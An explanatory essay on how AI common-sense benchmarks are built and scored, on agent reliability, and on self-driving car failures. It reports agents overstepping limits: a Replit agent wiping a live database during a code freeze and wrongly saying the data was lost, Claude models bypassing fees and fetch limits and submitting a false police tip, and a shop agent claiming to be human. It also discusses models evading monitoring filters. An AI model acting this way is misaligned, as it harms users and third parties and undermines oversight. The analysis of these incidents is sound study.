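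By 2023 GPT-4 had scored 95% on HellaSwag, but this may not show human-level common sense. Surge AI, a company that produces training data, had already found errors in 36% of the questions. Some errors were only bad grammar, but in other questions a rejected ending was as good as the official one. GPT-4 matched nearly all of this faulty answer key, so it may have learned patterns specific to the key rather than common sense alone.

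Even a well-formed question can be guessable. *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) gives an example from a popular test, which asks why somebody's body cast a shadow over the grass. The choices are that the sun was rising and that the grass was cut. The best system on that kind of question scored about 74% and people scored 100%, but a program could get this one right just because "shadow" and "sun" often appear together. A quick check is to show a model the answer options without the question. If it beats chance, the options contain clues to the answer.

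Designers now more often distort scores in the other direction, by keeping only the questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rejected any question that a leading model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) explained that this is why the first scores were so low, with GPT-4o at 2.7%. Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter, keeping a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The resulting score, as with Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, does not measure how often a model gets everyday questions right. Filtering also puts the models used to select the questions at a disadvantage.

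### Asking people

Tang writes that any human would answer BrainBench's questions correctly in seconds, but tested no people and lists this as a limitation. The human score may therefore be higher than 80.3%, but nobody knows by how much. More than a quarter of Wunderlich's respondents got the car wash question wrong, though it had looked just as easy.

Some of the categories make the claim doubtful because they cover errors that ordinary adults would not readily avoid. One covers "folk-physics misconceptions", which are by definition mistakes that many people make. Another covers underestimating exponential growth, and a third includes the assumption that a surgeon is a man, which makes an old riddle hard for people. Human answers would also have helped to interpret the three questions that every model got wrong on every run. Tang treats these failures as blind spots that the models share,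 but a wrong or ambiguous answer key would produce the same result.

Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes the test as 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions, with six options each. Nine people averaged 83.7%. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) page, they were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question, which is enough for a rough average but not for identifying bad questions, because a single wrong answer could be the person's mistake. An earlier version of the test's website, *Simple Bench*, put the score people could reach at over 90%, higher than the nine people's average.

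Older tests had more human data but collected it inconsistently. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists inconsistent human comparisons among the common faults of reasoning benchmarks, along with leaked questions and reliance on multiple choice. A fair comparison gives people the same wording and options as the model, enough time, and a reason to try.

### Keeping the questions private

Once a test is public, its questions and answers tend to end up in training data. OpenAI checked for this when it released GPT-3 in 2020 and found 132 Winograd schemas in the training data. The model scored only about 3 points lower on the questions that the check had not flagged, so leaked questions inflated the score but weren't the main reason for it. Outsiders rarely have the training data they would need to repeat this check.

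Keeping the questions secret is the obvious way to stop models from training on them. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of theirs. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave private test sets more weight in its overall index to make the index harder to game. BrainBench's questions are all public, so a high score from a model trained after their release will be weak evidence of common sense.

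Keeping questions private also means that outsiders can't check them for mistakes and have to trust whoever runs the test. SimpleBench's author notes in his newsletter, Signal to Noise, that its scores come from him rather than an independent tester. Testers also can't keep questions entirely secret from a developer if they have to send them to a model running on the developer's computers.

### Repeating and rewording

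Because a model's answers vary from run to run, BrainBench reports both accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and consistency is the share of questions that the model gets right on every run.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% |
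| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

The gap between the two ranges from 6 to 16 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking have almost the same accuracy, but Haiku is less dependable because more of its right answers are to questions it sometimes gets wrong.

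Tang says that each model answered every question ten times, but the number was almost certainly three. Ten runs of 100 questions would give 1,000 answers per model, but the published totals are out of 300, such as 241 correct for the best model. The changes that Tang reports within categories also come in steps of 6.7 points, which is one answer in 15, or five questions asked three times. With ten runs, the consistency scores would probably have been lower, because a model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of three right answers in a row but only a 35% chance of ten.

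Repeating an identical question can't reveal whether a model depends on its exact wording, as GPT-4 did on the Alice puzzle. Humanity's First Exam therefore groups its prompts into 136 families, each with one original and three variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and succeeded at least once on every family. But they averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required success across both repeated runs and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the strict score was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than the score for succeeding at least once per family.

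Tang translated the whole test into Chinese to vary the wording. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 66.6% to 64.0%, so the failures aren't limited to English. But Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking improved from 77.3% to 83.3%, higher than any model's score in English. Tang suggests that Chinese phrasing may disrupt patterns the model learned from English, though the improvement may also just be noise.

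### Scoring the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the options can give hints, and nobody offers a chatbot six options in ordinary use. Free-form answers are more realistic but harder to mark. BrainBench uses a language model as the judge. Tang reports checking its marks against those of human annotators but doesn't say how often the two agreed. A judge that checks only for the right conclusion may also give full marks for bad reasoning, such as Sonar's argument about calories in the car wash test.

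Refusals also complicate scoring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a graduate-level science test on which Claude Fable 5 scored 93% when an older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Either score can be right, depending on whether the reader cares about what the model knows or what a user would get.

The software around the model can matter even more. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the default set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which differed mainly in letting the model keep its earlier reasoning between steps. Instructions also affect scores. SimpleBench's prompt describes each model as an expert at reasoning that always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on a test full of traps. BrainBench gives no instructions,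 so scores from the two tests would not be comparable even if their questions were equally hard.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose Tang had written a different 100 questions of the same kind. The scores would have come out somewhat differently, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For *n* questions and a score of *p*, it is roughly

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error for the best BrainBench score is √(0.803 × 0.197/100), or about 4 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 72% to 88%. Readers of Tang's chart could easily miss this uncertainty, because the bars that look like error bars show the gap between accuracy and consistency.

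A model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so asking 100 questions three times each is less informative than asking 300 different questions. Putting 300 into the formula would therefore give too small a standard error, 2.3 points. The repeats do reduce the effect of chance a little. Tang's totals imply a standard error of between 3.4 and 3.7 points for the best model.

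So the best model's 40-point lead over GPT-4o is real, at least for questions like these. But Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-5.4 is smaller than one standard error on either score, which makes it weak evidence for the "fundamental differences" Tang infers between the two companies' models.

The category scores are much less reliable. Two categories tie as the hardest, at 40%, and one of them contains the boat question. With five questions each, the formula gives them a standard error of 22 points. Averaging over eight models doesn't help much, because they all answered the same five questions. In the category of actions that defeat their own purpose, the average was 72.5%, and at least one of the five questions was among those that no model ever got right. Replacing that question with an easy one would raise the average to 92.5% and move the category from twelfth hardest to second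 easiest.

Comparing two settings of the same model requires a different calculation. Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3% to 80.3%. If the two settings had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be almost 6 points. But they answered the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores and its effect on the difference largely cancels out. The right method is to subtract one setting's score from the other's on each question, then measure how much those differences vary.

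Tang publishes these differences only by category. With thinking, the model got 15 more answers right in some categories and 6 fewer in others, which accounts for the whole improvement. If the categories that Tang doesn't list stayed the same, the standard error of the 3-point gain is about 2.7 points. Thinking may well help, but a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

Tang also describes an "overthinking paradox", in which extended thinking makes some kinds of question harder, but the evidence is thin. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word. That is three answers out of 15, and all three could be to the same question. GPT-5.4 gained 13 points in the same category.

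### Scores of the newest models

All eight models that BrainBench tested now have successors, and it has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. SimpleBench is more up to date. One of the first models it tested, o1-preview, scored 41.7%. GPT-4o Mini scored 10.7%, below the 17% expected from random guessing, so the questions' traps did mislead it. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard with 76.4%.

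Models seem to have caught up with the human score since then. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, copied the standings on 8 September 2026 and listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, people at 83.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 82.4%. Tabbit marks the figures as unverified because it couldn't recheck the source, though its figure of 81.9% for the earlier Claude Fable 5 matches the SimpleBench website. The top model's 2.9-point lead over people could be due to chance, because the model's score rests on 213 questions and the human score on 225 answers, which makes the standard error of the difference at least 3.4 points. Anthropic and OpenAI now have newer versions of the two leading models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2.

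Models have more room to improve on tests that involve pictures or physical tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes one that Epoch AI staff made with a piece of IKEA furniture. They laid out and labelled the parts, gave the models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. In May the top models scored around 40%. Epoch AI had no proper human score, but people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. The hardest part is probably matching shapes to drawings, so this test too measures perception more than common sense.

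AA-Robotics is a broader physical test that measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports early scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2. The company is already adding harder tasks. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, so longer thinking may not fix the remaining failures.

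### From a score to a product

If one model does much better than another on a sound test, we can reasonably expect it to make fewer mistakes of that kind in a product too. A test can also show which mistakes to look for. GPT-4o never correctly answered BrainBench questions that depended on an object being present, and a company planning to use it for advice about errands would have wanted to know that.

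The error rate in the product is much harder to predict. Test designers pick questions because models fail them, whereas most of what users ask is easier, and some of it is stranger than anything on the test. A product also adds instructions, search results and tools to the model. Google's glue advice depended on what the search engine gave the model, so no test of the model alone would have caught it. High scores don't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

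Epoch AI's article on reasoning benchmarks suggests that failures on trick questions have little practical importance. On this view, they resemble human lapses of attention, and a model that makes such a mistake during a larger task will probably notice and correct it. That is plausible for writing software, where a mistake often produces an error message, but less so when the user gets only the first answer or the model has already spent money.

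The most direct way to find out how often a product fails is to sample real requests, run them through the whole product several times, and have people mark the results. If reviewers find no failures in *n* randomly chosen conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. So a product with no failures in 300 sampled conversations could still fail in 1% of all conversations, which is 10,000 a day if it handles a million.

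## Failures when language models act for people

Someone who gets bad car wash advice from a chatbot will probably notice the mistake before leaving the house. An agent, however, acts on its own conclusions. A long task may involve hundreds of steps, few of which the user reads. Some steps, such as sending a message or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo.

Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 100 steps without an error is

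0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%.

Real errors are not independent, and how they cluster strongly affects how many tasks an agent completes. Suppose every task has 100 steps. An agent that gets every step wrong in one task out of a hundred, because it misunderstands that task, and makes no other errors gets 99% of its steps right and completes 99% of its tasks. An agent that gets one step wrong in every task also gets 99% of its steps right, but it completes no tasks.

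When an agent misreads a task at the start, the mistake tends to carry through the rest of the task, because everything the model has already written affects what it writes next. Some steps are also much harder than others. But an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it, as Epoch AI argues, so a wrong step doesn't always ruin the task if the agent can undo it.

The simple calculation still works fairly well for averages. Toby Ord examined tests by the research group METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that the results fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take that person. On that model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks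 of under a minute.

### A shop run by a language model

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model's instructions were to run the shop as its owner and make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

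The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, saw its funds fall from about $1,000 to under $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost about $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

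The staff discount is the easiest of these errors to classify. Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were almost all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed that it was a problem and announced an end to discounts, but offered them again within days. So it had the relevant fact and could see what followed. Most adults would also agree that a shop can't make money by discounting nearly every sale below cost.

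Claudius's aim is less clear. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to do what customers asked. Putting customers' wishes ahead of profit would be a mild form of misalignment. But Claudius passed up the chance to sell the Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and earned about $85. So eagerness to please can't explain all of its errors, and common-sense failure fits them better as a whole.

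The customers were unusual, since many of them worked on AI and enjoyed goading the shopkeeper. Nobody ran a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The experiment therefore shows what kinds of mistakes the agent made, but not how much worse it did than an inexperienced person would have.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and costs. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. The Decoder reported that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But Seymour Cash approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave more of the credit to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Several things changed at once, so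 the experiment can't separate the effect of the procedures from that of the better models.

Some of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge rather than a lack of common sense. Both agents favored a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law, which few adults know about, bans trading in onion futures.

In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded Claudius, which was running a similar shop in their newsroom, to drop its prices to zero and give away a PlayStation 5. After Andon Labs added Seymour Cash, the journalists produced a forged board document that stripped Seymour Cash of its authority, and the shop began giving goods away again. An ordinary shop assistant might well believe one forged document, but would be unlikely to give away the whole stock because of it.

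### Taking orders from the public

A drive-through is a more ordinary test, since most customers are not trying to break the system. By August 2025, Taco Bell was using AI voice ordering at more than 500 restaurants in the United States, and the system had handled two million orders. In one widely shared video, a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the system keeps asking what he would like to drink with it. In another, a man orders 18,000 cups of water. Taco Bell told the Wall Street Journal that it was rethinking where to use the technology, and that people might handle orders better at busy restaurants.

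The Mountain Dew question may be a common-sense failure, but only if the system heard the words correctly. If it misheard the name of the drink, the failure was in perception, and a better microphone might fix it. An investigator would need the system's transcript of the order to know which. The order for water is famous, but it is a weaker example than it seems, because a human worker took over straight away, which is what the system should arrange when an order makes no sense. We can learn almost nothing about how often the system fails from a few videos out of two million orders.

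Companies can be liable even for errors that don't involve common sense. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The error concerned the airline's refund rules, which most adults wouldn't know. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

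### A deleted database

A coding agent can do more damage in less time. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his permission, but the agent ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

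The agent could repeat the instruction back to the user afterwards, so it had the information it needed. Anyone can understand an order to leave things alone, even a beginner who doesn't know which command empties a database. Nothing suggests that the agent wanted the data gone. It seems to have mistaken some empty search results for a fault and tried to repair it, so this was probably a common-sense failure.

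Lemkin also asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had panicked. News reports repeated this answer, but it is poor evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces the kind of explanation a person would give, and it may have no access to what led to the command. The log of what the agent read and wrote before the deletion is much better evidence.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating the development database from the live one, and worked on a mode that lets the agent discuss a plan without changing anything. Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion however poor the agent's common sense was, provided the agent didn't try to get around the separation.

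Newer agents are more resourceful, which makes that condition harder to take for granted. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, described asking Claude Fable 5 to find out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in a program. When he came back from doing something around the house, the agent was opening windows in his web browser and had reached the faulty dialog box, although he hadn't told it to control a browser and didn't think it could. It then moved on to a second browser. This did no harm, and many users would be delighted. But an agent with more ways to finish a job has to judge which of them its user would object to, and may have to do so when the user isn't there to ask.

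### Passing the butter

An agent that controls a robot must also deal with physical surroundings it can only partly see. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs had language models run a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera to help deliver butter in an office. The model chose actions such as driving to a point or taking a picture, and other software operated the motors. The tasks included finding the packages by the door, working out which one probably held the butter, noticing that the person who wanted it had moved, and waiting for that person to take it before driving off.

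The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts, while people steering the same robot through the same controls averaged 95%. Sharing the controls strengthens the comparison, because an awkward robot or a poor camera would have held the people back too. Models had the most trouble with multi-stage routes and with social understanding, such as waiting for the person to take the butter. Waiting was also where people lost most of their points, so some failures on that task may have come from uncertainty about what counted as finished.

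A single score on this test combines perception failures, such as not finding the butter in a photograph, with common-sense failures, such as driving away with the butter still on board. Models trained specifically for robots did no better than the others. All the models tested are now old.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on the websites of organisations that, unlike the people affected in the earlier cases, had not chosen to deal with an AI system. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching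 pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, filled in a form on a site where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On the page of an unsolved homicide, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of anyone.

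Anthropic judged that the incidents it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. It notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip, dated 18 July, until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay unacceptable and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

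These accounts are compatible. The tip did little harm only because it was marked as spam, which Anthropic had no control over. If it had reached a detective, they could have spent up to 81 days on a nonexistent witness before anyone at Anthropic gave warning.

The right remedy depends on whether the model failed to realise that a live form reaches real people, or realised it and went ahead. Answering the four questions only partly resolves this. The model clearly registered what the page was about, since it wrote a message to suit it. Nearly all adults would agree that nobody should send the police an invented sighting as an exercise. The model also appears to have been doing its job, which was to make up a task and perform it.

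Haiku 4.5 could almost certainly state, if asked, that a message sent through a police tip form goes to the police. But it may have taken the page for a copy made for testing, a reasonable guess for a model whose job was to perform "example tasks". The message doesn't show whether it did, because a model filling in a mock form would write the same thing as one that knew the form was real. Based on the published facts, a common-sense failure is the more likely explanation. The model could have worked out that a real webpage might have real readers, and that possibility alone was reason enough not to send the message.

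Anthropic has a different explanation for most of the behaviour it disclosed, which it calls "persistence". When Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That fits the models that got around fees and fetching limits, but it fits the tip poorly, because submitting the form didn't require getting around a restriction. Fortune mentions another case that sounds more like persistence, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

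An investigator could test these explanations by replaying the incident many times from the same point, with a clear statement added that the site is live and that detectives read every message. If the model then stops sending tips, it probably hadn't realised this before, but if it continues, ignorance was not the cause. In its investigation of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic ran this kind of test on another model, Claude Mythos 5, and found that it still attacked even as it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. That result can't be applied to Haiku 4.5, which is a different model and was not attacking anything.

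*If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses how to investigate a model that has done something alarming, such as deleting the code that monitors it, and argues that the remedy depends on why the model did it. If the model was merely confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

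For the tip, the equivalent of the simple filter is software that stops a model from submitting any form during a test. This would work on a model that hadn't thought about who reads the form. It would be less dependable against a persistent model, which might look for another route, as the models that used link-shortening services did. To cover both possibilities, Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches the behaviour.

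Adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions would be the easiest change and probably the least useful. The existing list already covered five kinds of action, and the model did something that wasn't on it. A person doing the same test would not have needed a rule about murder tips. No list will cover everything an agent might do on a random webpage, for the same reason that nobody managed to write down all of common sense by hand.

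### Measuring whether an agent is reliable

Developers usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes, and none of these incidents would have changed that figure much. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues propose twelve other measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The measures are based on how engineers assess systems whose failure can kill people.

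An agent is consistent if it does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions, even if it does the task badly. Two agents can both complete 80% of their tasks but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest, its owner can learn which jobs to give it. If the other has an 80% chance of success on every task, its owner can't predict which tasks it will fail.

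*τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service, where an agent looks up orders and issues refunds under a shop's rules. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25% when it had to succeed on all eight of eight tries. If every task had been equally hard and the tries independent, the second figure would have been only about 2%. So its failures were partly concentrated in certain tasks and partly a matter of luck, and a customer with a given problem could get a different result by asking again.

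Robustness is how well an agent keeps working when conditions change, such as when a tool stops responding or a user rephrases a request. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. An agent that is 90% confident should be right about nine times in ten, and it should be less confident on the tasks it gets wrong, so that a person knows when to step in. Replit's agent would have done badly on this measure when it wrongly told Lemkin that his data was gone for good.

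Safety covers how severe an agent's failures are and whether it stays within its limits. Average severity is particularly misleading because ninety-nine spelling mistakes and one deleted database average out to something mild. Engineers in fields such as aviation set a maximum probability for catastrophic failures, which they treat separately from everyday faults.

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues applied these measures to 14 models, using *τ-bench* and a set of general research tasks. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Agents often failed when they repeated tasks they had shown they could do. They handled tool failures fairly well, but rewording the instructions disrupted their performance more, much as changing the numbers disrupted GPT-4's performance on the Alice puzzle.

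The finding dates from February 2026, before any of today's leading models were released, so the gap may have narrowed since. On any fixed set of tasks it must eventually narrow, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But people give better agents harder tasks. If they keep delegating work near the limit of an agent's ability, they will keep giving it tasks that it completes only some of the time.

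The worst failures are also the hardest to measure. To show that its agent destroys data in fewer than one task in 10,000, a company needs to run about 30,000 representative tasks without the agent destroying any, by the rule for zero failures (3/*n*). It would have to repeat the test after any change to the model that might affect the result.

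## How a self-driving car decides, and where everyday knowledge comes in

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. Like an agent, it acts on its own conclusions, but it often has only seconds to catch a mistake and can't undo a collision. Most of these systems split driving into stages, each passing its results to the next, so investigators can often find the stage where an error began.

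One of the fullest public descriptions of such a system comes from the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It examined an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The technology has changed a great deal since then, but a driverless car still has to do the same jobs.

### From sensors to steering

The Uber car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light that bounce off objects, and this one had a range of just over 100 metres. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the car's radars could reach 180 metres. The car also used its cameras to read signs and traffic lights. None of these sensors can detect a child behind a parked van, but a driver who has watched the child walk behind it knows the child is still there and may step out on the other side.

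The software then groups the sensor readings into objects, tracks each object over time and assigns it to a class. Uber's classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". The Conversation mentions a Tesla that mistook a picture of a stop sign on a billboard for a real one, and a case of a yellow moon mistaken for a yellow traffic light. These were perception failures, but everyday knowledge would have helped. People use context to identify things, and they know that stop signs don't normally stand inside advertisements.

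The next stage predicts where each object will go. For most objects, Uber's software combined recent movements with a goal based on the object's class and position. For example, it treated a vehicle's goal as continuing along its lane. Human drivers rely heavily on everyday knowledge of what other road users are trying to do. Someone running towards a bus stop may cross without looking. Drivers who meet on a narrow street with cars parked along both sides have to work out who goes first.

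The planning stage chooses the car's own path. A common method is to generate many possible paths, give each one a cost, and take the cheapest. A simple version is

cost = *a* × collision risk + *b* × delay + *c* × discomfort + *d* × rule-breaking,

where the weights *a* to *d* determine how the car trades one aim against another. If *b* is too low, the car may wait indefinitely behind a parked lorry, and if it is too high, the car will push into gaps. But some facts shouldn't be traded off at all. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the officer's signal overrides the light, and a planner that merely makes running the light a little cheaper may still refuse to go. Language models made a similar mistake with the car wash question, when they weighed the need to bring the car against the distance.

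A detailed map supports all of these stages. Uber's staff drove each route manually while the sensors recorded its kerbs, lane markings, signals and buildings. The car later worked out its position by matching what it sensed to the map. But the map shows the road as it was when it was recorded. If a crew has since put up a barrier, a human driver will realise that people may be working behind it, even if nobody is visible.

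A system's operating domain is the set of roads, weather and times in which it is approved to drive. Uber's cars in Tempe could drive themselves on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the limit on routes, but the human operator had to judge the weather. In a car with nobody at the wheel, the system or its remote staff must decide when rain has become heavy or a wet road has flooded.

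A driverless car that is unsure what to do can ask remote workers for advice, which the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its staff answer questions from the car, which can reject their advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, and it says they do not monitor cars continuously. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some of them can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, though Waymo said this had happened only in training.

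Remote assistance lets a car draw on human common sense, but usually only if the software detects that it needs help, so a system that is confidently wrong won't request it. The advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all refused to say. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of a fleet's good driving decisions come from its software.

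### One network instead of several stages

Another approach is to train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents EMMA, a Waymo research model of this kind. It takes camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and a record of the car's recent motion, and produces the points the car should pass through next. Engineers don't have to list the classes of object or the goals each might have, because the network can learn from recorded driving. It can also learn things that drivers know but no engineer thought to write down.

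A single network also avoids losing information between stages. If the first stage of a conventional system reports only an unknown object, the planner may never receive the information that the object has legs. But a single network is harder to investigate, because nothing inside it has to correspond to "pedestrian" or "predicted path". Training on more driving doesn't guarantee common sense either, since unusual situations are rare in recordings too.

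Companies now mix the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect objects, and a slower one, built with Google's Gemini model, that interprets complicated scenes. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both components feeding another that produces driving actions and predictions about other road users. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems in much the same way. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that the fast component matters when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car.

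Three older accidents show how errors arise at different stages. The software involved is not a guide to how current cars perform, because Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020, General Motors closed Cruise in 2024, and Waymo has updated its software many times.

### Tempe, March 2018

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 pm when the Uber car hit and killed her. The car had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, while travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

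| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
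| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first error was in perception, because the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk, though every driver knows that people do this. The median had brick paving that looked like a path and four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there, which suggests that the city expected some people to try.

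The prediction stage made this error much worse. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the lane, although she had been moving across the road the whole time. A human driver who couldn't tell whether the shape ahead was a bicycle or a shopping trolley would still have seen which way it was going.

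Planning was the last stage to fail. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking. The company worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph. Any driver knows that braking is worthwhile even when a crash is unavoidable, because a slower impact does less harm.

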